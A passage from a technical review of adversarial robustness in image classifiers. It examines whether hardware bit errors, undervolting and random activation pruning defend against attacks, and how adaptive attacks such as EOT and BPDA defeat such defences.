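Researchers have tested noise in hidden layers against stronger attacks. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to one layer of a small network that classified greyscale pictures of clothing. They froze the network up to that layer, retrained the later layers on unaltered images with the noise present, and then attacked the network with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

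Noise modelled on the changes that AutoPGD images cause in the second layer gave 72% accuracy at an attack strength of ε = 0.04 and 25% at ε = 0.18. Noise modelled on the changes that random pixel noise causes did slightly worse at the lower strength, with 69%, but better at the higher one, with 33%. More noise helped against medium and strong attacks, but reduced accuracy on clean images. At ε = 0.10, raising the noise variance from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy from 45% to 55%.

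These gains are much larger than 2 to 8%, but the noise was also much heavier. The network's activations lie between −1 and 1, so a variance of 2.0 means a standard deviation of about 70% of the full range. The hybrid-memory errors probably had a standard deviation of about 2% of the full range in those tests. A network could hardly work with noise as heavy as Preble and colleagues used unless its later layers had learned to cope with it.

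Preble and colleagues also measured how attacks changed the activations of the chosen layer and made the noise largest in those directions. At ε = 0.10 in the second layer, this shaped noise gave 54% accuracy, compared with 26% for noise of equal variance in every direction. A chip designer can control the size of memory errors by setting the voltage and the number of weak cells, but cannot align the errors with the directions that attacks use.

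### Which layers helped

Moitra and Panda give one worked example of their search, for VGG19 at ε = 0.05. Errors in layer 1, 2 or 3 alone raised adversarial accuracy by more than 10%, and errors in layer 5, 6, 15 or 18 alone raised it by more than 5%. The example probably comes from CIFAR-100, because the final CIFAR-100 design uses layers 1, 2 and 5, which are all among these layers, whereas the CIFAR-10 design uses layer 4, which is not.

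The largest gains came from early layers, but layers 15 and 18 also improved robustness, and the network's last layer is number 20. Moitra and Panda expect errors in later layers to corrupt specific features, so their explanation cannot be complete. The final designs leave out both of these late layers and layer 3, which was among the best on its own. The gains from separate layers evidently cannot be added together, perhaps because noise in each layer corrects the classification of many of the same images while the damage to other images accumulates.

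This example also doesn't match the headline result, since single layers gained more than 10% at ε = 0.05 but the final claim for the best combinations is only 2 to 8%. The gain may shrink at higher attack strengths, and the headline range may describe those. Or some of the percentages may be relative, in which case "10% higher" than an accuracy of 30% would mean only 3 points. Moitra and Panda do not reconcile the figures.

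Preble and colleagues provide independent support for using early layers. Their noise worked best in one of the three convolutional layers and less well in the fully connected layers that follow. With noise of equal variance in every direction, the closest match to bit errors, accuracy at ε = 0.10 was 50% when the noise was in the first layer and 26% when it was in the second. The best layer also depended on the kind of damage to the image, and for motion blur it was the third. A layer chosen for its effect on one attack may be a poor choice for another.

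Moitra and Panda used FGSM both to choose the layers for the hybrid-memory design and to score them, which is a concern. If they also searched on the 10,000 test images, some of the reported gain may be luck.

A rough calculation gives the size of that effect. An accuracy of 20% measured on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If none of the 147 single-layer settings for VGG19 made a difference, the best of them would still appear to gain about one point by chance. Chance could therefore explain a good part of a 2-point gain, but not of an 8-point gain. If the search used only 1,000 images, the best setting would appear to gain more than 3 points. Moitra and Panda could have avoided the problem by setting aside a few thousand training images for the search.

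### Compared with adversarial training

The best adversarially trained networks far outperform anything claimed for bit errors. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.76% and its adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 74.97%. The adversarial accuracy is within half a point of the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the clean accuracy is about 2 points higher than that leading model's. The clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of Moitra and Panda's ResNet18 without any errors.

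More recent work has not changed the record much. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) improved the training of a smaller vision transformer, which reached 95.13% accuracy on clean images and 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255. At 2/255, it classified 91.74% of attacked images correctly.

Adversarial training can take a great deal of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, describes a leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with about 74% adversarial accuracy. Training it took 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that adversarial accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

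Ordinary adversarial training is a fairer comparison for a low-overhead defence. Huang and colleagues list a standard version, trained without artificial images, that reaches 84.62% accuracy on clean images and 55.27% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Across the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.59 points. The bit errors lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by 6.14 points, which is not much less. In return for their loss, adversarially trained models on that leaderboard correctly classify an average of 53.44% of AutoAttack images, whereas an ordinary network gets almost none right.

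The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Moitra and Panda used a weaker attack at higher strengths. A proper comparison would require testing the hybrid-memory networks at 8/255 against a multi-step attack that allows for the errors. RobustBench could not easily host such a test. As Huang and colleagues explain, the leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness during classification, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and testing them properly takes more care and computation. That rule would exclude a design with redrawn errors, but not a single chip with completely fixed errors.

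### Whether retraining would recover the lost accuracy

Moitra and Panda suggest that retraining the noisy network on clean images could restore some of the lost accuracy, but they give no results. Such retraining would take much less computation than adversarial training, but it would remove one of the design's main advantages, which is that it works on a network that is already trained.

It is also unclear how training with noise would affect robustness. A network that learns to ignore the errors might lose any benefit they bring, because errors that no longer change the margin cannot correct the classification of an attacked image. But the training might also push ordinary images further from the decision boundaries and make them harder to attack.

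Preble and colleagues' experiment favours the second possibility, because their networks became more robust when retrained on unaltered images with the noise present. However, clean accuracy still fell as they added noise, so retraining did not remove the trade-off. By contrast, adding random noise to the training pixels barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier.

When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit errors, it failed badly on other patterns. A manufacturer using low-voltage memory would therefore have to retrain the network for each chip, or train it once on many random patterns and accept a less exact fit.

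## Attackers who allow for the noise: the case of random activation pruning

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the hybrid-memory design. Moitra and Panda, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, tested it only with attacks that did not account for the noise. The closest evidence comes from stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a software defence that other researchers have attacked while allowing for its randomness. SAP also disturbs the activations of a trained image classifier and needs no retraining. In its first tests, it seemed to give much larger gains than 2 to 8%.

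### Dropping activations at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed setting some activations to zero each time the network processes an image. Large activations are more likely to survive than small ones. In a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP works as follows:

1. It gives activation j the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|h|.
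2. It draws r activations with these probabilities, and the same activation can come up more than once.
3. It sets every activation that never came up to zero.
4. It divides each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

Dividing each kept activation by its probability of being kept preserves its original value on average. In a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r = 4, the largest is kept 87% of the time and becomes 4.6 when kept, while the smallest is kept 34% of the time and becomes 2.9. SAP does this in every layer, whereas the hybrid-memory design puts errors in only three layers.

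Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20, a smaller network in the same family as ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10. SAP lowered its clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under FGSM attack, SAP raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 points when the attack changed each pixel by 1, 2 and 4 levels out of 255, but lowered it by 5.2 points at 16 levels. These attacks already allowed for the randomness by averaging the gradient over 100 random prunings.

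Dhillon and colleagues also ran a multi-step attack with 10 prunings per step. The table gives SAP's accuracy under this attack and on adversarial images that they computed on the ordinary network.

| Attack strength (levels out of 255) | Ordinary network (%) | SAP, attack computed on SAP (%) | SAP, attack computed on the ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
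| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

In the last column, as in the hybrid-memory tests, the attacker ignored the noise. There, SAP gained almost 20 points at a strength of 4 levels. But the attack that ignored SAP did more damage than the one that allowed for it. Since knowing more should not make an attacker weaker, this is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to the heavy computation and noise involved in attacking SAP directly. The attacks were also short, with only four steps at the highest strength in the table.

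Dhillon and colleagues also tried simpler kinds of randomness. One of these, adding bell-curve noise to the activations of the same trained network, is closer to bit errors than SAP is. It gave no robustness against an attack that averaged the gradient, and accuracy dropped quickly as either the noise or the attack grew stronger. The researchers could not explain why SAP worked when the other methods failed.

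### Averaging out the randomness

A random classifier gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. Let L(x, y; b) be the loss on image x with true label y when the randomness takes the value b, which could be one set of pruned activations or one pattern of bit errors. The attacker does not know the next b, so the best aim is to raise the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore draws k values of b and computes

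g = (1/k) · [∇ₓL(x, y; b₁) + … + ∇ₓL(x, y; bₖ)]

PGD then moves each pixel according to the sign of g, with new draws at every step.

The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies between draws. Suppose that, for each pixel, one draw gives the true average gradient plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation five times the size of that average. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.2, and one draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging k independent draws divides the noise by √k, so the ratio rises by a factor of √k.

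| Draws averaged | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pixels with the right sign (%) | Share of the full effect on the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 74 | 47 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 84 | 68 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 98 | 95 |

The last column subtracts the pixels that move the wrong way from those that move the right way, assuming that every pixel matters equally. A defence tested against one noisy gradient could therefore look strong even though 100 draws would restore almost the whole attack. Taking many small steps also helps the attacker, because mistakes in different steps partly cancel.

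Allowing for the noise requires more computation. With 100 steps and 100 draws per step, an attack takes 10,000 gradient calculations per image. Dhillon and colleagues needed about 0.6 hours on eight graphics processors to run a one-step attack on 512 images with 100 draws, and about 6 hours with 1,000. Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra computation should not count in a defence's favour, because slowing an attack does not make the classifier more robust.

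### How SAP failed

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with PGD, averaging 10 gradients at each step. They reported accuracy of 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

However, the attack had targeted a different version of SAP from the one its developers designed. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the original defence averages its outputs over many runs before choosing a label, a step that Carlini's re-implementation left out. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without this step, the re-implementation had to draw twice as many activations in each layer, which meant less pruning and a weaker defence.

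When Dhillon and Carlini ran the same attack against the correct version, which averaged 100 runs, it produced their chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images, even with more than 10,000 steps at ε = 0.031. Adversarial images computed on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, so the attacker again did better by ignoring the defence.

The next attack combined the two approaches. It ran each image forward through SAP but left out the pruning when computing the gradient backwards. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031.

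The division in SAP's last step probably explains why averaging alone was not enough. If a weak activation survives 1% of the time, SAP multiplies it by 100 when it survives, and the gradient through it grows by the same factor. Ten draws will usually miss that activation, and if they include it, their average will give it far too much weight. This may also answer the question that Dhillon and colleagues left open, since simple bell-curve noise does not distort the gradient in this way.

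SAP's history weakens the case for the hybrid-memory design. SAP gained almost 20 points against a noise-unaware attack, but the final attack left it with almost no robustness, although that attack was about twice as strong as the strongest in the first table. The hybrid-memory design's claimed gain of 2 to 8% was also measured against a noise-unaware attack. The erratum also shows that a reasonable adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, which is a risk for anyone testing such a design.

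### Computing a gradient through a bit flip

Another difficulty with bit errors is that a bit flip has no useful derivative. The chip rounds each activation to a whole number before storing it, so a tiny change to the activation usually leaves the stored bits unchanged, and the derivative is zero. Occasionally the change makes the stored number jump.

Athalye and colleagues deal with such operations by running them normally in the forward direction and replacing them with a smooth approximation in the backward direction. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Memory is supposed to return the number that the chip stored, so the natural approximation is the identity function, whose output equals its input and whose derivative is 1. An attack on the hybrid-memory design would repeat these steps:

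1. Draw a pattern of bit errors for the noisy layers, using the known error rates.
2. Run the image forward, rounding the activations and flipping the chosen bits.
3. Compute the gradient backwards, treating the rounding and the flips as the identity.
4. Do this for k patterns, average the gradients and take one PGD step.

The approximation should be good here. Only the low-order bits are at risk, and most of the stored numbers are probably correct. Unlike SAP, the errors also do not multiply any activation by a large factor. The gradients from different patterns should therefore be fairly similar, and a moderate number of draws may be enough. But Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless the attacker applies it very carefully, so a tester should try other gradients too.

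An attacker who uses the identity approximation still needs to average over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that randomly drops pixels and then reconstructs the picture. Its developers had tested it with the identity approximation but had not averaged over the random drops, so Tramèr and colleagues added this averaging (EOT). Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) list the defence's accuracy under the combined attack in *Stochastic Security* as 15% at 8/255, compared with 94% on clean images.

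Some attackers may not need to draw samples at all. Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, attacked an MNIST classifier with bell-curve noise in its first layer. They calculated approximately how the noise spreads through the network, which gave each category's final score a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the true category k scores higher than another category i is then

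½ [1 + erf((μₖ − μᵢ) / √(2(σₖ² + σᵢ²)))]

where erf is the error function from statistics. The attacker can differentiate this expression directly and use it as part of the loss. With a noise level of σ = 0.6, a single FGSM step computed in this way left the classifier almost as vulnerable as one without noise.

This was a small test on an easy dataset, but a stronger attack could only have made the result worse for the defence. Although individual bit errors do not follow a bell curve, the next layer adds up many of them, so their combined effect should roughly follow one, and a similar calculation might work for the hybrid-memory design.

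### If the errors change on every run

When a chip's bit errors change from run to run, the attacker looks for one altered image that fools the classifier under most error patterns. The defence would then protect only the images for which no such alteration exists, apart from occasional runs where the error pattern happens to defeat the attack. Judging by stochastic activation pruning (SAP), both such images and such runs would be rare.

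Researchers disagree about how to count attacks that fail only because of a lucky random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker prepares the image against an average of many draws and then faces a single new one. On this view, EOT is not enough to measure robustness, because an attack on the exact draw would be stronger. But if a chip's errors are unpredictable, no attacker can know the exact draw, and the remaining protection is real for a single attempt.

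Randomness offers much less protection when the attacker can try again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They found that making a defence deterministic simplifies testing without weakening a truly robust defence.

### If the errors stay in place

With fixed errors, the result depends on whether the attacker can map the weak cells. Someone who has the chip could write known patterns into its memory and read them back at the operating voltage, or run the forward pass on the chip. The attacker then faces a slightly altered but predictable network and can use PGD with the identity approximation, without averaging. An ordinary network classifies almost no images correctly under a strong attack at 8/255, and a few fixed errors in its low-order bits are unlikely to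 change that, so the defence would probably give no protection against this attacker.

An attacker without access to the chip can simulate many chips with the same voltage and the same ratio of strong to weak cells, and average over their error maps. A few maps would not be enough. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in the developers' test of a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture. The developers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizings, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. When Athalye and colleagues drew new resizings throughout the attack, accuracy fell to 0.0% at ε = 0.031.

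Fixed errors that the attacker cannot map might preserve slightly more of the defence than errors redrawn on each run, because resubmitting the same image to the same chip does not help. If an altered image works against 80% of error patterns, chips with the other 20% will resist it every time. The attacker can still try a different image, and the advantage disappears once someone maps the chip's errors.

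Real low-voltage memory seems to have both persistent errors and errors that vary, so the strongest attack would keep the persistent ones fixed and average over the others. A simulator that redraws every error cannot represent this attack, so it would overstate the protection against an attacker who has the chip.

### How other random defences have fared

Some random defences keep part of their robustness when the attacker allows for the noise. Hill and colleagues protect an ordinary classifier by first applying 1,500 small random corrections to the image, guided by a separate network that has learned what natural images look like. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 78.9% when the attack ignored the corrections and 54.9% when it combined EOT with the identity approximation, so the first test overstated robustness by 24 points. Unlike bit errors, however, these corrections pull an altered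 image back towards natural ones.

Recent tests are similarly mixed. *DRIFT* (2025) reports adaptive attacks, with perturbations of up to 4/255, on two classifiers protected by BaRT, an older defence that applies a random series of changes to each image. Accuracy fell below 10% with BaRT but stayed above 50% with the paper's own defence.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a random classifier with a clean accuracy of 86.8% was 76.1% accurate under 100 steps of PGD and 81.8% accurate under Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. But the paper does not present its tests as a worst case. Images computed on a different network suggested that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce accuracy further. Such images also gave the first sign of SAP's weakness.

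Averaging also works without gradients. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker who averaged the outputs of repeated queries succeeded almost 80% of the time against random noise in the image and about 70% against noise in the hidden layers.

### A test that would settle the question

A fair test of the hybrid-memory design would attack Moitra and Panda's four networks with the BPDA and EOT procedure above, using at least 100 steps from each of several random starting points. The tester would increase the number of draws from 1 to 10, 30 and 100, and continue until accuracy stopped falling. Attack strengths would run from 1/255 through 8/255 and on to changes large enough to reduce any classifier to guessing. If accuracy stayed well above chance at those largest changes, the attack would be flawed.

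The tester would also try adversarial images computed on the error-free network and a query-only attack, and keep whichever attack worked best on each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Running the same attacks on the error-free network and comparing the two networks' adversarial accuracies directly would avoid the problems with adversarial loss. Testing a third network, with Gaussian noise of the same variance in the same layers, would show whether bit errors have any advantage over ordinary noise.

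Each attack would need three versions. In the first, the errors change on every run. In the second, the errors are fixed and the attacker has a map of them. In the third, the errors are fixed but the attacker knows only their rates, and the tester averages the results over many simulated chips. Stutz and colleagues used 50 error patterns in their tests of ordinary accuracy, which would be a reasonable number here too.

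When a noisy classifier's answer varies between runs, its score depends heavily on the rule for counting an image as correctly classified. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image correctly on 60% of runs.

| Scoring rule | Chance that the image counts as correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One run | 60 |
| Majority vote over 101 runs | 98 |
| Correct on all of 5 runs | 8 |

Hill and colleagues argue for judging a random defence by its average output over many runs. Some of their images received varying labels when about 10 runs were averaged, but consistently correct labels when about 150 were. That rule suits a defence that averages its outputs when deployed. In Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021), *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, averaging 50 runs raised the clean accuracy of a very noisy ImageNet classifier from 72.9% to 77.8%.

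Running each image more than once would cancel the energy savings of a low-voltage chip. The energy-efficient hybrid design saves about 35% of the energy in activation memory, so two runs per image would use about 29% more than a single run at full voltage. The main score should therefore be the accuracy of one run. *DIGN* (2026) follows the same rule, with an attacker who knows the distribution of the noise but not the next draw. The tester can estimate single-run accuracy by classifying each attacked image 100 times and averaging the share of correct labels. The tester should also report the chance of five correct labels in a row, which measures protection against an attacker who can retry.

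The runs used for scoring must be separate from those used to construct the attack, or the tester may mistake an unlucky draw for a successful attack. If noise alone causes a wrong label on 1% of runs, a tester who checks the label after each of 100 attack steps has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error, even if the attack has no effect.

The test should use all 10,000 CIFAR test images, and the noisy layers should be chosen using other images. The standard error of each accuracy would then be at most half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect a gain near the top of the claimed range and probably one near the bottom. If the noisy and error-free networks had the same accuracy under the strongest attack, the reported gain would be due entirely to the attacker not allowing for the noise.

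## Undervolted accelerators: errors during inference and during training

Undervolting an ordinary chip gives much less control over which bits are at risk than designing a hybrid memory does, because errors appear wherever a signal arrives late and can hit high-order bits. In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) proposed letting these errors occur while a trained classifier labels images. Omidi and colleagues undervolt the chip only during training and run the finished network at the normal voltage.

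### Bit flips after every convolution layer

Majumdar and colleagues divide a chip's voltages into three ranges. The chip makes no errors in the safe range, makes occasional errors in the critical range and stops working in the crash range. The manufacturer would find each chip's critical range by lowering the voltage in steps and running a self-test. The defence relies on errors that recur in the same places on one chip but occur in different places on different chips.

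The researchers tried undervolting an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, but a processor on the same supply line kept crashing between 0.660 and 0.648 volts. They therefore ran the chip normally and injected random bit flips into the units that multiply and add. For the main experiments, they used a software simulation that injected errors after every convolution layer of an 8-bit network. As the error rate rose, accuracy on ordinary images fell in almost the same way in the simulation and on the FPGA. Since both sets of errors were artificial, the match does not show that undervolting would produce errors of this kind.

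The error rate in these tests is the share of a layer's outputs that contain an error. It ranged from 0.02% to 2%. In the main tests, half the bits of each affected output flipped. Four random flips in an 8-bit number change it by about a third of its full range on average, whereas the hybrid memory's errors could not exceed a quarter of the range.

The networks were VGG16, trained on ImageNet, and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10. The tests used 1,000 ordinary images per dataset but only 100 adversarial images for each of ten attacks.

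### One noisy run or two runs compared

The simpler version of the defence, called correction, classifies the image once at low voltage and accepts the label. It succeeds only if the errors restore the true label. The other version, detection, classifies the image at normal voltage and again at low voltage, and flags it as adversarial if the two labels differ. Detection is easier because any change of label is enough, but an ordinary image whose label changes causes a false alarm.

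On the undervolted FPGA, correction used 28 to 33% less energy than an ordinary run. Detection used 67 to 72% more, because it needs two runs.

An earlier software method also used noise to detect adversarial images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added random noise to an image's pixels many times and measured how the category scores changed. The scores of attacked images tended to shift back towards the true category, while those of natural images moved in no particular direction. Their explanation is that an attack usually depends on the exact details of one image, so small disturbances weaken it. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99% of PGD images and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of natural ones.

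Roth and colleagues did not use the noise to correct labels directly. They argue that unstructured noise usually reduces accuracy too much for the number of labels it restores. Their detection test did not stay secure for long. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), published five months later, is about bypassing it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another attack, which combined PGD with a custom objective to exploit flaws in the test.

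### What the errors do without fine-tuning

Undervolting alone gave poor results on ImageNet. With half the bits flipped in each affected output, the network kept the right label for 77.4% of ordinary images. It corrected between 4% and 28% of attacked images across the ten attacks, with an average of 18%.

Detection averaged 92% in the same test, so the errors moved roughly three quarters of the attacked images to a category that was neither the attacker's nor the true one.

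A high detection rate is of little use if the errors also change the labels of ordinary images. With single-bit errors and no fine-tuning, the simulated chip detected 87 to 100% of attacked images, but only 25.3% of ordinary images kept their label. At the highest error rates, accuracy on ordinary images fell almost to zero. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that undervolting alone is feasible only at low error rates, where it detects fewer than 80% of attacks.

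Their solution is to fine-tune the network on each device:

1. Select a random sample of less than 0.6% of the training images, or at most about 7,700 for ImageNet.
2. Record the original network's probabilities for each image, softened so that the less likely categories also carry information.
3. Run the images through the undervolted network and measure how far its probabilities differ from the recorded ones.
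4. Return to normal voltage, compute the gradient and adjust the weights.

The training minimises

−(1/|X|) Σₓ Σᵢ Pᵢ(x) log Mᵢ(x)

where X is the sample of images, Pᵢ(x) is the recorded probability of category i and Mᵢ(x) is the noisy network's probability. The network thus learns to reproduce its old answers despite the errors. The accelerator could not train networks, so this step also took place in simulation.

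After fine-tuning, the network still classified 89.9% of ordinary images correctly and corrected an average of 52% of attacked ones, with a range of 10 to 66%. The average detection rate stayed at 92%. Fine-tuning therefore produced most of the correction, and a defence that needs it cannot be used on a trained network without modifying that network.

Part of this gain may not come from hardware errors. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an attack computed on the original network works less well on the new one. Majumdar and colleagues compare undervolting alone with two kinds of fine-tuning under errors, but they don't test the fine-tuned network at normal voltage, which would have isolated the effect of the errors. The use of softened probabilities makes this test more important, because defensive distillation also used them and Carlini and Wagner defeated it.

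A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be a problem in practice, because if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine. Majumdar and colleagues got about the same performance from a much simpler method, which smoothed each image with a small median filter and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10 this detected 85.4% of attacks and kept 93.2% of ordinary images, compared with 81.25% and 93.5% for undervolting with fine-tuning. On ImageNet, undervolting detected more attacks than the filter (85.2% against 79.4%) but kept slightly fewer ordinary images.

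### Why the errors undo some attacks more often

The correction rate depended strongly on the attack. The table gives results for ImageNet with half the bits flipped. EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also favours changing few pixels, and L₀, L₂ and L∞ are three measures of the size of the change. Some attacks target the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and others target a "next" category chosen by a fixed rule. Confidence is the average probability that the error-free network assigns to the wrong label.

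| Attack | Label the attacker wants | Confidence (%) | Corrected, undervolting alone (%) | Corrected after fine-tuning (%) | Detected after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any wrong label | 63.9 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| DeepFool | any wrong label | 79.6 | 17 | 38 | 76 |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂ | least likely | 75.3 | 23 | 65 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂ | next | 76.3 | 28 | 66 | 96 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | least likely | 91.8 | 19 | 63 | 100 |
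| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | next | 94.7 | 25 | 62 | 96 |
| Carlini-Wagner L₀ | least likely | 84.4 | 13 | 49 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L₀ | next | 92.9 | 19 | 51 | 92 |
| EAD | least likely | 100 | 16 | 61 | 100 |
| EAD | next | 95.5 | 17 | 59 | 94 |

With other patterns of bit flips, the fine-tuned network corrected 9 to 12% of FGSM images and 33 to 41% of DeepFool images. With 100 images per attack, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for FGSM and 5 for the others. The gap between FGSM and the other attacks is therefore real, but most of the differences among the Carlini-Wagner and EAD attacks could be due to chance.

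The results do not fit the pattern expected from the margin example, in which images further past the decision boundary are harder to correct. In that pattern, DeepFool images should be among the easiest to correct, because the attack stops soon after crossing the nearest boundary, and high-confidence images should be the hardest. But FGSM produced the lowest confidence and the fewest corrections, while EAD images with a confidence of 100% regained their true label 61% of the time. Confidence is, however, only a rough measure of distance.

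The size of the change to the image does not explain the pattern either, although Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the defence works best against attacks that change the image very little. The L₀ attacks made more than three times as large a total change as FGSM, and the errors corrected about half of them.

The attacker's aim probably matters more. FGSM and DeepFool accept any wrong label, so they tend to push an image into a similar category, such as another breed of dog. Errors can then change the label to other similar categories without restoring the true one. The other attacks aim for a specific category, often an unrelated one. Once errors disrupt such an attack, the true category may be the next best match.

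FGSM is still unusually hard to undo. The system recovered the true label for about 50% of the DeepFool images it detected, 49 to 69% of those from targeted attacks and only 14% of those from FGSM. FGSM takes a single step, so it cannot tailor its change to an image as closely as an iterative attack can. If Roth and colleagues are right that close tailoring makes attacks fragile, a cruder attack should survive noise better. Running FGSM with a chosen target and the Carlini-Wagner attack without one would distinguish between the two explanations.

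### Attacks with high confidence

Within a single type of attack, distance does matter. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, varied a setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack that controls how decisively the wrong category must win. For a target category t, the attack minimises

max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −k)

along with the size of the change, where Zᵢ is the network's score for category i. When k = 0, the attacker gains nothing by raising the target's score beyond that of its nearest rival. When k is larger, the attack continues until the target leads by k.

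Samavatian and colleagues tested defences that disturb the computation by a fixed amount, such as simplified multipliers and reduced numerical precision. They measured confidence as the number of standard deviations between the winning score and the average score. Above a confidence of 8, these defences detected fewer than half of the adversarial images. Most also corrected fewer than 20% of the images as confidence increased.

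Adding more noise did not solve the problem. When the researchers injected errors directly into the activations, the defence detected very few attacks at error rates below 50%. At a rate of 100%, it detected most attacks but also flagged 80% of ordinary images.

The attacker can gain the extra confidence with little added change to the image and without knowing anything about the hardware errors. On VGG16, raising k from 10 to 70 increased the total change to the image, measured by the L₂ distance, from 1.69 to 7.43. Spread over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the larger figure is a typical change of about 5 levels out of 255. Feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies the image in several ways and compares the results, caught 84% of the weaker attacks but only 6% of the stronger ones.

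*DNNShield* therefore adjusts the noise to the confidence of each image. The system runs the network normally, then again with randomly selected weights removed. It removes more weights when the first answer is more confident. It compares the full lists of probabilities instead of just the top labels, and makes further runs when the result is unclear. It detected 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, another standard network, with false alarms on 6% of ordinary images. An undervolted chip would need its voltage reset for every image to do something similar.

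### Attackers who allow for the errors

Majumdar and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence, both using the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet. The first added random errors to the network while designing the adversarial image. The second designed its image on another device with its own fixed pattern of errors.

The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the system detected at each error rate.

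| What the attacker used | 0.2% errors | 0.4% errors | 0.8% errors | 1% errors | 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 88 | 90 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Another device | 81 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 100 |

The perfect scores at 2% came at a rate where about a fifth of ordinary ImageNet images lost their label even after fine-tuning.

In neither test did the attacker use the target chip's own errors, which someone who had the device could map. That attacker would face two predictable networks, f at normal voltage and f_b with the chip's errors, and could look for an image that gives both the same wrong label:

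minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(f(x′), t) + ℓ(f_b(x′), t)]

Here t is the wrong label, ℓ is a loss that falls as the network favours t, and c sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change to the image small. If both runs return t, the detector finds no disagreement. The two networks have the same design and similar weights, so images that fool both are probably common.

The test with another device used only one error pattern, but an attacker without the chip could average the second loss over many simulated devices. An image designed on one pattern may fail on others, as did the network that Stutz and colleagues trained on a single pattern. A stronger attack could therefore reduce the detection rate well below 81%.

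Samavatian and colleagues went further in attacking their own defence. They searched for adversarial images whose output probabilities resembled those of an ordinary image from the target category. At one setting, every image fooled the unprotected network, and 5% on VGG16 and 16% on ResNet50 also escaped detection. The typical pixel change on ResNet50 was under 6 levels out of 255. At a more aggressive setting, only 31% of attempts on ResNet50 fooled the unprotected network. Of those, 61% escaped detection, but the changes to the images were clearly visible.

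They also tried EOT, but it did not converge on successful adversarial images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because averaging gradients also failed against the original version of stochastic activation pruning until Dhillon and Carlini removed the randomness from the backward pass.

### Faults that change on every run

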